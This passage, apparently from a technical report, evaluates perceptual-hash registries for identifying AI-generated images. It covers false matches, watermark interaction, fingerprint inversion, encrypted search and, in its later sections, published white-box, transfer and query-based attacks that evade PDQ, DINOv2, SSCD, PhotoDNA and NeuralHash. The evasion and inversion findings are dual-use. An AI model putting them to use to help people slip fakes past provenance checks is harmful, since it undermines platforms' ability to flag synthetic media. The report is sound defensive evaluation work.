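| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| pHash, 256-bit version | 49.4% | 47.6% | 0% |

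The right entry still came first about as often as before. Detection fell because unregistered variants of registered designs counted as false matches, and a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejected most of the genuine altered copies. Detection ended up between 17 and 24 percent for every rechecked method except the long version of pHash, which had no usable threshold. The choice of method had mattered far more when the registry was clean.

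Duplicates also lowered detection rates for audio. The music collection listed some recordings under two track numbers. Chromaprint detected 36.4 percent of altered copies before Kazempourradi and colleagues corrected for this, and 70.4 percent afterward.

A registry should match a recoloured or remounted version of a registered photograph if the operator wants to know whether the artwork is the same, but not if the operator wants the record of that exact file. In 216 queries with such variants, SSCD reported a match 139 times, the small DINOv2 network 96 times, PDQ 31 times and pHash 3 times. No method had a false-match rate above 0.7 percent on different photographs of the same product.

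Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that a service interested in the artwork group its variants under one entry. A match to a variant then no longer counts as an error, so the threshold doesn't have to exclude it. They also recommend that any service treat a match as a pointer to possible records.

### A second check with local features

Another possible remedy is to examine each candidate match more closely before reporting it. Kazempourradi and colleagues used SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive small details such as corners and spots, to pair details in the query with those in the stored original. A second algorithm, RANSAC, then counted how many of the pairs fitted one consistent shift, rotation or change of scale. The system accepted a match only if enough pairs fitted.

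Adding the check did not improve detection when they held false matches to the same level on the photographs used for setting thresholds. The small DINOv2 network detected 61.2 percent of altered copies on its own and 60.9 percent with the check. They also tried a much looser first threshold to see whether the check could recover copies that the strict threshold had rejected. Holding false matches down then required 266 matching details, and detection fell to 26.8 percent.

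Requiring 12 matching details cut the small DINOv2 network's false matches from 180 to 104 out of 26,820 queries and lowered detection by less than one point. PDQ's false matches fell from 267 to 134, and its detection fell by 1.4 points. An operator with a strict limit on false matches may find that worthwhile, but the check needs the original picture, which a registry that stores only hashes doesn't have.

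Most of the remaining false matches were near-copies, which share the registered picture's details and layout. A geometric check can show that two pictures have content in common, but not whether one came from the other.

### Images made from similar prompts

An AI generator's registry could fill with variants much faster than a shop's catalogue, because people reuse popular prompts, ask for several versions of one idea and make small changes to pictures they like. No published study appears to have measured how often such images match one another's registry entries, so the evidence is indirect.

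The closest evidence comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*. They ran each prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting noise, and measured the similarity of the results with SSCD. Ordinary prompts usually produced diverse images, but certain prompts gave nearly the same picture every time and had clearly higher similarity scores. A registry that used SSCD could easily confuse two users' images made from one of these prompts.

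Huang and colleagues searched for these unusual prompts as a way to prove who owns a model, and did not estimate how often users come across them. The prompts were also specific to the model, as those that produced near-identical pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a much weaker effect in version 2.1, and vice versa.

Newer models may produce less varied images even from ordinary prompts. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports that recent models often produce overly similar images from a fixed prompt, because one component of the network's internal features settles to nearly the same value early in generation, whatever the seed. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) also found that current models often lack diversity. But that study had people judge features such as the colour of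 an apple, and images of red apples can differ enough in layout for a hash to separate them.

Running a recorded prompt and seed again may produce a variant of the registered image rather than an exact copy. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six text-to-image models with a fixed prompt and seed, comparing images generated alone with images generated in a batch. In most cases, the batch produced a different but equally valid image. Changing the type of graphics processor had a similar effect.

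The catalogue results don't carry over directly to a generator that registers everything. Each variant from that generator would have its own entry, so an unaltered copy should match that entry exactly. If someone crops or compresses the copy, another variant's entry may be a closer match. The match would then point to the right system but possibly the wrong user or time, which matters if the operator uses it to identify an account.

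Images from outside the registry are a greater danger. Another company's model may produce a similar image from the same prompt, and the registry would credit that image to the wrong system. Genuine photographs are also at risk. Huang and colleagues note from earlier research that diffusion models can closely reproduce some of their training images. If the system registers such a reproduction, the original photograph may match it.

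An operator can measure these risks before launch by generating several images for each of a large set of real user prompts, registering some of the images, and searching the registry with the rest. Running the same prompts through other companies' models would show how often the registry attributes an image to the wrong system.

### How many test items a claim needs

If an operator searches with *n* unrelated items and sees no false match, the true false-match rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *q* per search, the chance that *n* independent searches produce no false match is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A standard two-sided 95 percent confidence interval excludes any *q* for which this chance is below 2.5 percent. To show that *q* is below 0.1 percent, the operator needs 3,688 unrelated items with no false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues give this number for watermark detectors, and the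 same arithmetic applies to a registry.

As a rule of thumb, *n* must be about 3.7 divided by the target rate. Claiming a 1 percent rate takes 368 clean items, and claiming the 0.01 percent rate in the illustration above takes about 36,900. With one false match, the 0.01 percent claim takes about 55,700 items.

The test items must be independent, and altered versions of one picture are not. Kazempourradi and colleagues set image thresholds using 27,684 queries, but these were 36 versions each of only 769 photographs. Even with no false matches, the test could have shown only that the per-query false-match rate was below about 0.5 percent. For video, with only 20 clips, the confidence intervals for the false-match rates reached 17 percent.

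A small set of unrelated items also makes the threshold unstable. Kazempourradi and colleagues recalculated their results on many random resamples of the photographs. The 95 percent interval for pHash's detection rate ran from 0 to 38 percent, because some resamples contained enough identical codes to leave no usable threshold. PDQ's interval was 48 to 50 percent.

Each query is compared with every entry, so a benchmark provides more data for testing per-pair rates than per-query rates. Even so, the benchmark's 2.74 billion comparisons were too few for Kazempourradi and colleagues to test a per-pair rate of 10⁻⁹, the level that would guarantee a 1 percent per-query limit for ten million entries. They required at least five false pairs before reporting a rate, and the benchmark would contain about 27 at 10⁻⁸ but fewer than three at 10⁻⁹. They also warn that a rate based on only five pairs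 is imprecise, because the comparisons are not independent.

Measuring the per-query false-match rate on a registry of the intended size is more practical. The number of unrelated items needed for the test then depends only on the rate the operator wants to show, not on the size of the registry. Photographs taken before the generator existed are safe to use as unregistered items, provided they resemble what people upload now. If the registry is still small, the operator can fill it with more images from the same generator, including several for each prompt, and repeat the test as real entries replace them.

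## Deciding what to register, store and disclose

Even the best threshold can't match an image that nobody registered. An operator has to decide which outputs to register, when to hash them, what to keep with each hash and who may search the registry. Some of these choices are hard to reverse. For example, an operator who keeps only the hashes can't rehash the outputs when a better hash function appears.

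### Which outputs the registry covers

The registry that Mohit and colleagues propose leaves out companies that decline to join and people who download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. A developer could distribute such a model with software that registers each output, but users could delete the software or work offline.

Singhi and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect every image on the internet to be registered, so their system falls back on a classifier. The share of images that go unregistered may grow, because Young, Vaughan and colleagues expect people to create more and more content offline on local devices (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft, 2026).

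Regulation does little to close this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their outputs in a machine-detectable form. The European Commission published a code of practice for this duty on 10 June 2026. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the code proposes signed metadata and watermarks as the main mechanisms, with fingerprinting or logging as optional. The law firm Freshfields says the first draft had required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary".

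When a registry covers only some AI-generated images, the lack of a match is weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of the images on a platform are AI-generated, and that the registry covers 40 percent of those and detects 60 percent of the copies it covers. It would then find 24 percent of the AI-generated images. The probability that an image without a match is AI-generated would be about 25 percent, down only from 30 percent. Even if every generator took part, that probability would be about 15 percent, because the registry would still miss 40 percent of copies.

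An operator can make a failed search easier to interpret by publishing which models the registry covers and when each one joined. Without this information, a platform can't tell whether an image falls outside the registry's coverage or is covered but missing from the registry.

A participating service must also choose which of its outputs to register. Registering only downloaded images would keep the registry smaller, which reduces false matches, but would miss previews that users screenshot. Photographs that users upload for light editing need separate rules, since an entry for the edited version may also match the genuine original.

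### Hashing the file that users receive

Many generators add a watermark to each image. If the software computes the hash before adding the watermark, the registry stores the hash of a version the company never releases. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the watermark's effect by adding TrustMark, an open-source watermark, to registered photographs and comparing each with its unmarked original.

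| Fingerprint | Marked images that no longer matched their own original |
|---|---|
| ISCC Image-Code | 62.0% |
| DINOv2-S, keyed code | 21% |
| SSCD | 17.7% |
| ISC21 winner | 9% |
| DINOv2-S | 5.7% |
| PDQ | 0.3% |

The watermark alone, which is meant to be unnoticeable, pushed these images past the threshold without any cropping or compression. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the ISCC result to the step that trims plain borders. On a white background, a faint watermark changes how much the software trims, which shifts the rest of the picture. Images without plain borders would probably be affected less.

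Registering the code of an unmarked image can also make altered copies of the watermarked version harder to detect. The ISCC code detected 47 percent of these copies when the registry held the code of the marked image, but only 19 percent when it held the code of the unmarked one. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise computing the fingerprint on the watermarked file that the service publishes. The choice made little difference for PDQ, but they tested only one image watermark in this experiment, and another could affect PDQ more.

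Signing comes last because a C2PA manifest can include the fingerprint as a soft binding, so the software must compute the fingerprint before it signs the manifest. The full sequence is watermark, hash, signature. If the service later adds a logo or crops the picture for a preview, the new version may need its own registry entry. A resized version usually doesn't, because nearly all the methods in the benchmark tolerate resizing.

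### Getting the same hash on every machine

Like the Marr–Hildreth hash, the wavelet hash wHash gave different results on the benchmark's server and laptop. It differed on 14 percent of the test images, by as many as 31 of its 64 bits, which is about the distance expected between unrelated pictures. Both hashes depend on filtering steps whose rounding varies between processor types. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise operators to avoid such hashes or to have everyone use the same implementation.

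Tiny rounding differences in DINOv2 vectors rarely matter when software compares the vectors directly, but if a code keeps only the sign of each number, they could flip one of its bits when a value is very close to zero.

The test used identical lossless files on both machines, so it could not reveal differences in how they decode a compressed file. Another experiment in the benchmark found such differences. Two machines decoded the same videos into identical frames in YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour. They then converted those frames to RGB, the red, green and blue values that most neural networks use, and got different results despite using the same version of a software library. This changed up to two of the 256 bits that a watermark detector read. Kazempourradi and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with fingerprints, but any video hash computed from RGB frames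 starts with the same altered pixels.

An operator can guard against this by specifying the decoding and colour conversion along with the hash, and by giving each platform test files with their expected codes. Each entry should also record the version of the hash function. A second design by Singhi and colleagues, which splits each hash among several parties, lets the model's owner update the function. It stores no images, so after an update the old entries would still hold old codes, and every search would have to use both functions.

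### Keeping originals, thumbnails or codes alone

Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches by hand, because hashes can collide and attackers can manipulate them. Reviewers can't do this if they have only two similar hashes. Storing at least a thumbnail solves the problem, but Young and colleagues warn that it can significantly raise storage costs.

For video, even the fingerprints can be large. In the benchmark, vPDQ, which stores PDQ hashes of individual frames, needed about 157 bytes for a five-second clip, while TMK+PDQF needed about 263 kilobytes. A hundred million such clips would take about 16 gigabytes with vPDQ and 26 terabytes with TMK+PDQF.

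Keeping full originals also lets software line up a suspicious copy with the original and show where someone changed it. For a moderator, that is far more useful than the number of bits by which two hashes differ. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this approach with the locally edited photographs described earlier. Their software aligned 95.6 percent of the edited images with the originals. They then scored how well a simple comparison of pixels marked the edited area, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly marked pixels. The score was 0.75 when the software already had the right original. When it first had to find the original, the score was 0.73 with SSCD, 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with the ISCC code.

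A database of originals is the most damaging thing an operator could leak, and keeping one may conflict with promises to users. Singhi and colleagues cite a rule that DALL-E's operator must delete user data within 30 days unless it removes identifying details or needs the data for legal or security reasons. As a compromise, they suggest that the parties running the registry encrypt each stored image and decrypt it together only under agreed conditions, such as a very close match. That would allow review without giving any single employee or company free access to the images.

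### What a code reveals about its image

Even if a registry stores only fingerprints, someone may be able to reconstruct images from them. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how much of an image a neural network could recover from its fingerprint. They trained the network on the fingerprints of the 100,000 distractor photographs, then had it produce 64-by-64-pixel thumbnails of 5,000 registered photographs it had never seen.

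The thumbnails made from unkeyed DINOv2 vectors were recognisable in colour, layout and type of object. They scored 0.183 against the true images on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, while a plain average of all the images scored 0.539.

The researchers also used each thumbnail to search for its own original among the 5,000. The search succeeded for 1.7 percent of thumbnails from the small DINOv2 network, 0.9 percent of those from SSCD and 0.2 percent of those from PDQ, compared with 0.02 percent for guessing. An attacker would therefore seldom identify the exact photograph, but could often tell what kind of thing it showed. The photographs were all product pictures from one catalogue, which probably made them easier to reconstruct than a varied collection would be.

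Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, studied a setting where a leak would do much more harm. Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, helps people remove intimate images of themselves taken before they turned 18. The user's device sends only a PDQ hash of the image, and the website assured users that nobody could recreate an image from it. Hawkes and colleagues reconstructed celebrity portraits from four kinds of hash, including PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, with modest computing resources. The reconstructions often showed the person's hair colour, face shape and some of the background.

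Hawkes and colleagues' reconstructed images are stronger evidence than their numbers. The reconstructions, made from PDQ hashes, matched the originals on an average of 54.8 percent of PDQ bits, but unrelated images match on about 50 percent. They interpret 50 percent similarity as recovering half of the image's features, which overlooks this baseline. Portraits also resemble one another, so it is hard to tell how much detail came from the hash without a comparison against an average face. Even so, the two studies together support Hawkes and colleagues' advice to treat perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images.

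An operator that puts a raw fingerprint in a C2PA manifest as the soft-binding value would disclose a rough version of the picture to anyone who opens the manifest, even if they don't have the picture. The same risk applies to the registry of Mohit and colleagues, because its public commitments are useful for independent checking only if the checker can also read the full hashes.

### What a secret key adds

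The keyed DINOv2 code is meant to limit this leak by using a secret random matrix held by the operator. When Kazempourradi and colleagues trained the reconstruction network with a different matrix, it produced little more than the average image and identified originals no more often than chance. When they trained it with the right matrix, it identified 0.8 percent of them, about half the rate for the unkeyed vectors.

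The protection therefore depends on the key staying secret, and Kazempourradi and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out an attacker who could invert the codes. They compared attackers who had the right key with attackers who had a wrong one, but did not test an attacker who lacks the key and has seen many images alongside their real keyed codes. A service that publishes its keyed codes in manifests attached to the images would give outsiders such pairs.

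The keyed code detects fewer altered copies than the full vectors, and platforms can't compute a matching code without the key. The operator must either share the key with every platform, in which case one leak exposes all the codes, or have the platforms send it their users' pictures.

An operator can change a leaked key only if it has the original vectors or images, because it can't recalculate the codes under a new matrix from the old signs. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend keeping raw vectors on the operator's servers and publishing only keyed or opaque identifiers. An opaque identifier, such as a random number that points to an entry, is the safer choice for a manifest because it reveals nothing about the picture. The registry then does the matching privately.

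### Who may search

Young and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to watermarking tools, and the same levels suit registries. A private tool is for a small group such as the company's own staff, a restricted one also serves selected partners such as journalists and social media platforms, and a public one is open to everyone.

Public lookup lets newsrooms, researchers and ordinary users check a picture, and lets outsiders measure the error rate. It also lets attackers submit altered copies to learn which ones still match, and unlimited queries let them keep trying. Young and colleagues warn of similar "oracle attacks" on public watermark detectors and call for extra safeguards before a company releases one. Someone could also flood a registry with requests to take it offline before a disinformation campaign.

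The amount of detail in each answer matters as well. Mohit and colleagues propose showing a similarity score with each match, calculated as

S = (1 − d/64) × 100

where *d* is the Hamming distance between the two codes. A distance of 2 gives a score of 96.88 percent. Anyone can turn the score back into the exact distance, so it reveals how close an altered image is to the threshold. A plain yes or no reveals less. But limits on answers and queries would achieve little in a registry whose hashes are public, since an attacker could copy them and search offline.

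Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals. They don't think fingerprinting can provide high-confidence validation, so registry matches would be among the weaker signals. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a public detection tool, but Young and colleagues think a tool that checks signed metadata or watermarks is enough. On that reading, a company could comply while restricting access to its registry.

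Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to verify the operator's claims, as with OpenAI's internal search tools. An operator could offset this by giving independent testers accounts with high query limits, and could give approved platforms lower limits and log their searches. C2PA has specified a common interface for looking up a manifest from a watermark or fingerprint, so platforms need not build a separate connection for each registry.

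Search results can also compromise privacy. If a photographer removes their name from a picture's manifest before posting it, a fingerprint search might still lead to an earlier manifest that contains the name. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends telling creators about this trade-off when they use a repository that supports such searches. An AI service can take an equivalent precaution by returning the model's name and the date, and keeping account details and prompts in a separate system.

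### Searching without decrypting

Restricting access protects the registry from outsiders, but the operator can still read every query. When a platform sends hashes of its users' private images, those hashes can reveal some of the images' content. Encrypted search is meant to hide the queries from the operator and the entries from everyone.

The prototype by Singhi and colleagues encrypts each of the 96 bits of a DinoHash code separately. For each entry, the server applies XOR to the encrypted bits, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For the codes 10110010 and 10010011, XOR gives 00100001. The server adds up the ones to get the distance, here 2, and compares it with the threshold.

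A final step combines the outcomes for all entries into one encrypted bit, which is 1 if any entry matched. The bit doesn't identify the matching entry, so a platform would need a further step to learn which system made the picture.

Speed is the larger obstacle. Comparing two codes took 0.137 seconds on a server with 56 virtual processors, and searching 1,000 entries took more than 100 seconds. At that rate, one server would need about 16 days to search ten million entries, and answering in ten seconds would take roughly 137,000 servers. Sorting the codes into buckets would avoid most comparisons, but Singhi and colleagues note that such indexes can't be combined with their encryption without giving up some privacy. They suggest spreading the work over many untrusted computers, which is safe because none of them can decrypt anything. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation,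 and they concede that the design may not be practical at large scale.

Faster alternatives require more trust or protect less. In the iris-matching system of Worldcoin, a digital identity project, several servers each hold a share of the data and search it together. The data stays private as long as the servers don't collude to reconstruct it. Apple's Wally hides a user's query among fake ones. It searches only part of the database, which makes it faster but somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't hide the database from the company that runs the search.

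Hawkes and colleagues propose that image-removal services use private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. They knew of no existing protocol for their case, in which a third party runs the service and a small set of reported hashes is compared with billions of stored ones. Basic private set intersection also finds only identical hashes. It would catch many recompressed copies, since most of the police images in the earlier PDQ test kept the same hash after format conversion, but it would miss copies whose hashes had changed by even a few bits.

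Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from submitting one altered copy after another and seeing whether each one matches. The operator can count the searches from each account but can't see that they are all for nearly the same picture, so an encrypted registry needs stricter query limits than an ordinary one.

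## Testing against deliberate evasion

Crops, captions and recompression break some matches by accident, whereas an evader deliberately chooses a change that alters the hash but is small enough that viewers still see the same picture. How often this works depends heavily on the rules of the test, so a figure such as "20 percent evaded" is of little use in judging a particular registry unless those rules are also given.

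### What an evasion test has to specify

A tester first has to decide what the attacker knows. Besides white-box and black-box attackers, Singhi and colleagues describe grey-box attackers, who have the model's training data or raw output scores. Some black-box attackers use transfer attacks, in which they work out a change that fools other, publicly available networks and hope that it also fools the one the registry uses. They never contact the target while doing this, so they leave nothing in the registry's logs and query limits can't stop them.

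If attackers query the registry, the tester must state how many searches they get and whether each one returns the full hash, a distance, or only a yes or no.

The test also needs a limit on visible change, because an attacker could otherwise evade the hash by replacing the whole picture. Testers usually cap either the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, or the total change across the image.

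Evasion tests should measure success at the threshold the registry will actually use. A stricter threshold makes evasion easier because a copy needs to change less before it stops matching. An operator who tightens the threshold as the registry grows therefore helps evaders. Loosening the threshold offers little protection. In *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*, Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022) evaded a learned copy detector even at thresholds that they estimated would falsely flag between 45 million and 900 million images a day.

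Finally, the sample has to be large enough to support the claim. By the same arithmetic as for false matches, an attack that fails on all 100 images in a test could still have a true success rate of about 3.6 percent. The test is good evidence that the attack usually fails, but if a service has a million registered images, the attack could still work on 36,000 of them. The 3.6 percent figure applies only to the attack tested, and a better one may succeed more often.

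### White-box attacks in the October 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked 100 registered product photographs at each setting. They ran the real hash on the finished image and counted a success if its score fell below the threshold for one false match in ten million pairs. They did not recompress the image before hashing it, although many platforms would, so the figures don't show how many of the changes would survive an upload.

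The white-box attacker succeeded on all 100 images against each of the learned descriptors: DINOv2-S, SSCD, the ISC21 winner, the image network OpenCLIP and the keyed DINOv2 code. The attacker changed no pixel value by more than 2 steps, which viewers can't see. Given these results, the attack's true success rate is probably at least 96.4 percent for each descriptor.

PDQ held out longer, and its results depend on how much change the attacker may make.

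| Largest change to any pixel value | PDQ matches broken, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 22 | 14–31% |
| 4 steps | 56 | 46–66% |
| 8 steps | 97 | 91–99% |

The other hand-designed hashes were weaker. At 2 steps, the attacker evaded pHash for 74 percent of images and the ISCC Image-Code for 81 percent. The ISCC code's border-trimming step, which also made it sensitive to watermarks, contributed to its weakness against evasion.

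PDQ's advantage is therefore limited to a narrow range of barely visible changes, and it matters only if the attacker keeps the original framing. The earlier results showed that trimming a picture's edges defeats PDQ, even if the attacker does not know how PDQ works.

### Attacks built without the target

Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, using DINOv2-S, SSCD and OpenCLIP as the stand-in networks. They allowed changes of up to 8 steps and used a somewhat looser matching threshold of one false match per million pairs. The altered images evaded every version of DINOv2 and SSCD, but only 10 percent evaded the ISC21 winner, and none evaded PDQ or the 256-bit version of pHash. The ISCC code lost about half its matches.

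The successes against DINOv2-S and SSCD are unsurprising, since the attacker had those networks. The result for the ISC21 winner better indicates how well a learned descriptor resists an attacker who lacks it. But that result comes from one attack using three substitute models, and an attacker with substitutes more similar to the target might do better.

A secret key protects less against evasion than against inversion. The secret matrix converts a public network's output vector into the code, but the number of bits that change depends mainly on how far the vector turns. An attacker who can turn the vector far enough can therefore usually change the code without knowing the matrix.

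The audio benchmark used 60 registered tracks. A white-box attacker evaded CLAP, the network that describes what a recording sounds like, on every track by making very quiet changes. Chromaprint still matched all 60 altered tracks, which puts the attack's true transfer rate to Chromaprint below about 6 percent. But simple, slight changes in pitch or tempo were enough to defeat Chromaprint, audfprint and the ISCC audio code on the typical track.

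The video results followed the same pattern on 30 clips. The attacker evaded the DINOv2 and SSCD video descriptors on every clip, while vPDQ, TMK+PDQF and the ISCC video codes still matched every attacked clip. With so few clips, the true rate at which the attack transfers to these hashes could be as high as 11.6 percent. The thresholds were also loose, so a copy had to change more to avoid a match than it would in a strict registry. The neural descriptors mostly tolerated a small crop, but it broke the typical match for all the video hashes, so no video method withstood both the crop and the attack.

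### A second baseline, from August 2026

Two months earlier, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight hashes in *Double Down on Defense* to measure how much a new defence improved them. They used 300 images, 100 each from two photograph collections and a set of Stable Diffusion outputs. Without the defence, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on average and black-box attacks 20.6 percent.

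The white-box average is representative of most of the hashes, because the attacker reached a 100 percent success rate on six of the eight. The six include DinoHash, even though it was trained to resist adversarial changes.

The black-box average combines very different rates for individual hashes. Averaged over three limits on visible change, the evasion rate was 73.1 percent for SSCD, 35.2 percent for NeuralHash, 15.6 percent for DinoHash and 2.3 percent for ViT2Hash, another learned hash. It was zero for two of the eight hashes, both of which came from a method designed to give provable resistance to attack (Yang, Liu and colleagues 2025, *CertPHash*).

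One of those zeros comes from the hash Sun and colleagues call C-PDQ, which matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs at the threshold they used. A hash that matches everything is very hard to evade but useless to a registry. Excluding C-PDQ raises the black-box average to about 23.5 percent.

### Why the two sets of figures don't line up

The two studies' success rates for black-box attackers, 0 percent against PDQ and 20.6 percent against other hashes, are not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues did not test PDQ, and their attacker had a different task.

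The largest difference is the size of the permitted change. Sun and colleagues measured total change across all the colour values in a 512-by-512 image. Their smallest limit produced an average total of 39.3, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change to each one:

39.3 / √(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 0.044, or about 11 steps out of 255

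The same calculation gives about 26 steps for the middle limit and 52 for the largest. The benchmark's 2-step limit corresponds to a typical change of about 1 step, so even the mildest attack in Sun and colleagues' study altered the picture about ten times as much.

Viewers would notice the changes to the images. On SSIM, a similarity measure that gives 1 to identical pictures, the white-box attacker's images scored about 0.62 at the smallest limit, 0.33 at the middle one and 0.17 at the largest. Someone trying to pass off a convincing fake would probably not want to post images altered at the largest limit. At the smallest limit alone, the black-box average falls from 20.6 to about 11 percent.

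The thresholds also differ. Kazempourradi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each hash, based on observed false matches. Sun and colleagues accepted a match for any hash when no more than 20 percent of the bits differed. They found no false matches for DinoHash, NeuralHash or SSCD among 2,000 unrelated pairs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.18 percent per pair. The benchmark's limit on the false-match rate is about 18,000 times lower. If a large registry needed a stricter threshold than 20 percent, these hashes would be easier to evade in practice than Sun and colleagues found.

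"Black-box" also meant different things in the two tests. Sun and colleagues let the attacker query the target up to 1,500 times per image and see the distance after each query, whereas the transfer attacker in the benchmark got no feedback. A registry that answers only yes or no gives an attacker less feedback than the first setup but more than the second.

The studies agree that an attacker who has a learned hash function can evade it almost at will, whether the images are product photographs, ordinary photographs or AI-generated.

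### Earlier attacks and a dissent

Researchers had already shown between 2021 and 2023 that attackers could evade NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, and Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, doubted that such hashes were robust enough for government proposals to scan images on people's own devices. The 2026 results show that white-box evasion still works against newer hashes, including one built for registries of AI images.

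The evidence on black-box attacks is less settled. According to Imperial College London's *New USENIX Security paper*, the attack by Jain and colleagues succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of images. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, object that earlier studies gave attackers too much freedom, since almost any black-box attack will succeed with unlimited queries and no limit on how much the image can be distorted.

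They repeated the test on 100 photographs with caps on both, allowing the attacker about 5,000 queries to the hash function per image. The best of several attacks evaded PDQ for 1 percent of the images, NeuralHash for 28 percent and PhotoDNA for 92 percent. They cite an earlier attack on PDQ that reached 73 percent, but with up to eight million queries.

The number of queries an attack needs matters to an operator. If a registry allowed an account 1,000 searches a day, 5,000 queries would take five days and eight million would take about 22 years. The success rates are harder to apply to a registry. Madden and colleagues counted a success only when at least 30 percent of the bits had changed, because most pairs of different images differ by more than that. For PDQ this means 77 bits, but the recommended limit for a match is about 31. A copy whose hash changed by 50 bits would have escaped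 a registry using that limit, yet counted as a failed attack in the test. The 1 percent figure therefore probably understates how often the attack would have worked.

Their general conclusion, that all three hashes are notably robust, also sits badly with a 92 percent success rate against PhotoDNA.

| | Kazempourradi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 product photographs | 300 photographs and AI-generated images | 100 photographs |
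| Black-box attacker | No queries | 1,500 queries, sees distance | About 5,000 queries, sees hash |
| Counts as evasion | Score below a threshold set for each hash | More than 20% of bits changed | At least 30% of bits changed |
| White-box success | 100% on learned descriptors; 22–97% on PDQ | 98.6% on average | Not tested |
| Black-box success | 0% on PDQ; 10% on the ISC21 winner | 20.6% on average | At most 1% on PDQ, 28% on NeuralHash, 92% on PhotoDNA |

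### Whether secrecy helps

Since white-box attackers do so much better, an operator might keep the hash function secret. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much this could help. At 8 steps, attackers broke 97 percent of PDQ matches when they knew the function and none when they worked only from other networks.

PDQ's code is public, so an attacker facing a PDQ registry can download it and work offline, without querying the registry. Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because, they say, companies keep their hash functions proprietary. That was a fair description of PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses under non-disclosure agreements, but not of PDQ.

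Secrecy can also end without warning. Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009. In March 2026, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave a mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images, which made white-box attacks possible. NeuralHash stayed secret for a much shorter time because Apple had put it on phones, where outsiders could extract it.

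A registry would struggle to keep such a secret for long if many generators and platforms have to compute the same hash. An operator can instead keep the function on its own servers and have platforms send in the pictures, with the loss of privacy already described. Some companies evidently prefer this. Kazempourradi and colleagues found nine fingerprints on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods in September 2026. All were proprietary services except the ISCC code and one entry that is really a cryptographic hash.

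A service that takes this approach should also keep its network's weights private. The transfer results for DINOv2 suggest that a secret threshold or final step adds little protection when the rest of the hash comes from a model anyone can download. Private weights probably make attacks harder, but an operator whose security depends on them needs a replacement hash ready in case they leak.

### Whether evaders matter if they are few

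The other common reply is that most people who repost a picture just screenshot it, crop it or add a joke, and aren't trying to evade detection. If so, operators should choose a hash primarily for its robustness to ordinary edits, and consider resistance to attack second.

Deliberate evasion has little effect on a registry's average detection rate when few copies are altered to evade it. Suppose a registry detects 65 percent of ordinary copies and none of the deliberately altered ones. If 1 percent of copies are deliberately altered, the overall detection rate is 0.99 × 65, or about 64.4 percent. Choosing DINOv2-B over PDQ for its tolerance of crops would raise the rate by far more than the 0.65 percentage points lost to evasion.

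The average is a poor guide to harm, however. The people with the most reason to evade a registry are those running frauds or propaganda campaigns, which are a main reason for building one. Also, if someone alters a fake to evade the hash before first posting it, everyone who reshares that file spreads a copy that evades the hash, without altering anything themselves. The share of copies that escape then depends on how widely people share the altered file, and hardly at all on how many people know how to make one.

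Evasion does not always take skill. Ordinary edits can defeat PDQ and most audio fingerprints, so an evader who uses them looks the same as a careless reposter. This weakens the case for counting "attackers" separately. An operator would do better to ask how easily someone can break a match while keeping the picture useful, and to include simple edits among the attacks.

The attack studies help little in estimating how often people try to evade registries. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, had some success against Google's and Yandex's live image search engines, which shows that deployed services can be vulnerable, but the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. Kazempourradi, Sun and Madden and their colleagues also made all their own attacks, and none of them counted attempts on a working registry.

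An operator who stores two kinds of fingerprint could begin to count evasion attempts. In the benchmark, crops and small rotations tended to break PDQ matches but not DINOv2 matches, while attacks on learned networks did the opposite. An upload that PDQ matches closely but DINOv2 misses is therefore worth a moderator's attention. Some of these uploads will be innocent, and the count would miss evaders who crop the picture or attack both hashes, so it would be a crude estimate, but unlike the laboratory figures it would come from real uploads.

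## Testing against deliberate collisions

When evasion keeps the registry from matching a copy to its registered original, the platform treats the copy like any other unregistered upload. A deliberate collision instead makes the registry return a record of origin for a picture it never held, and a moderator who trusts that record may label a genuine photograph as synthetic.

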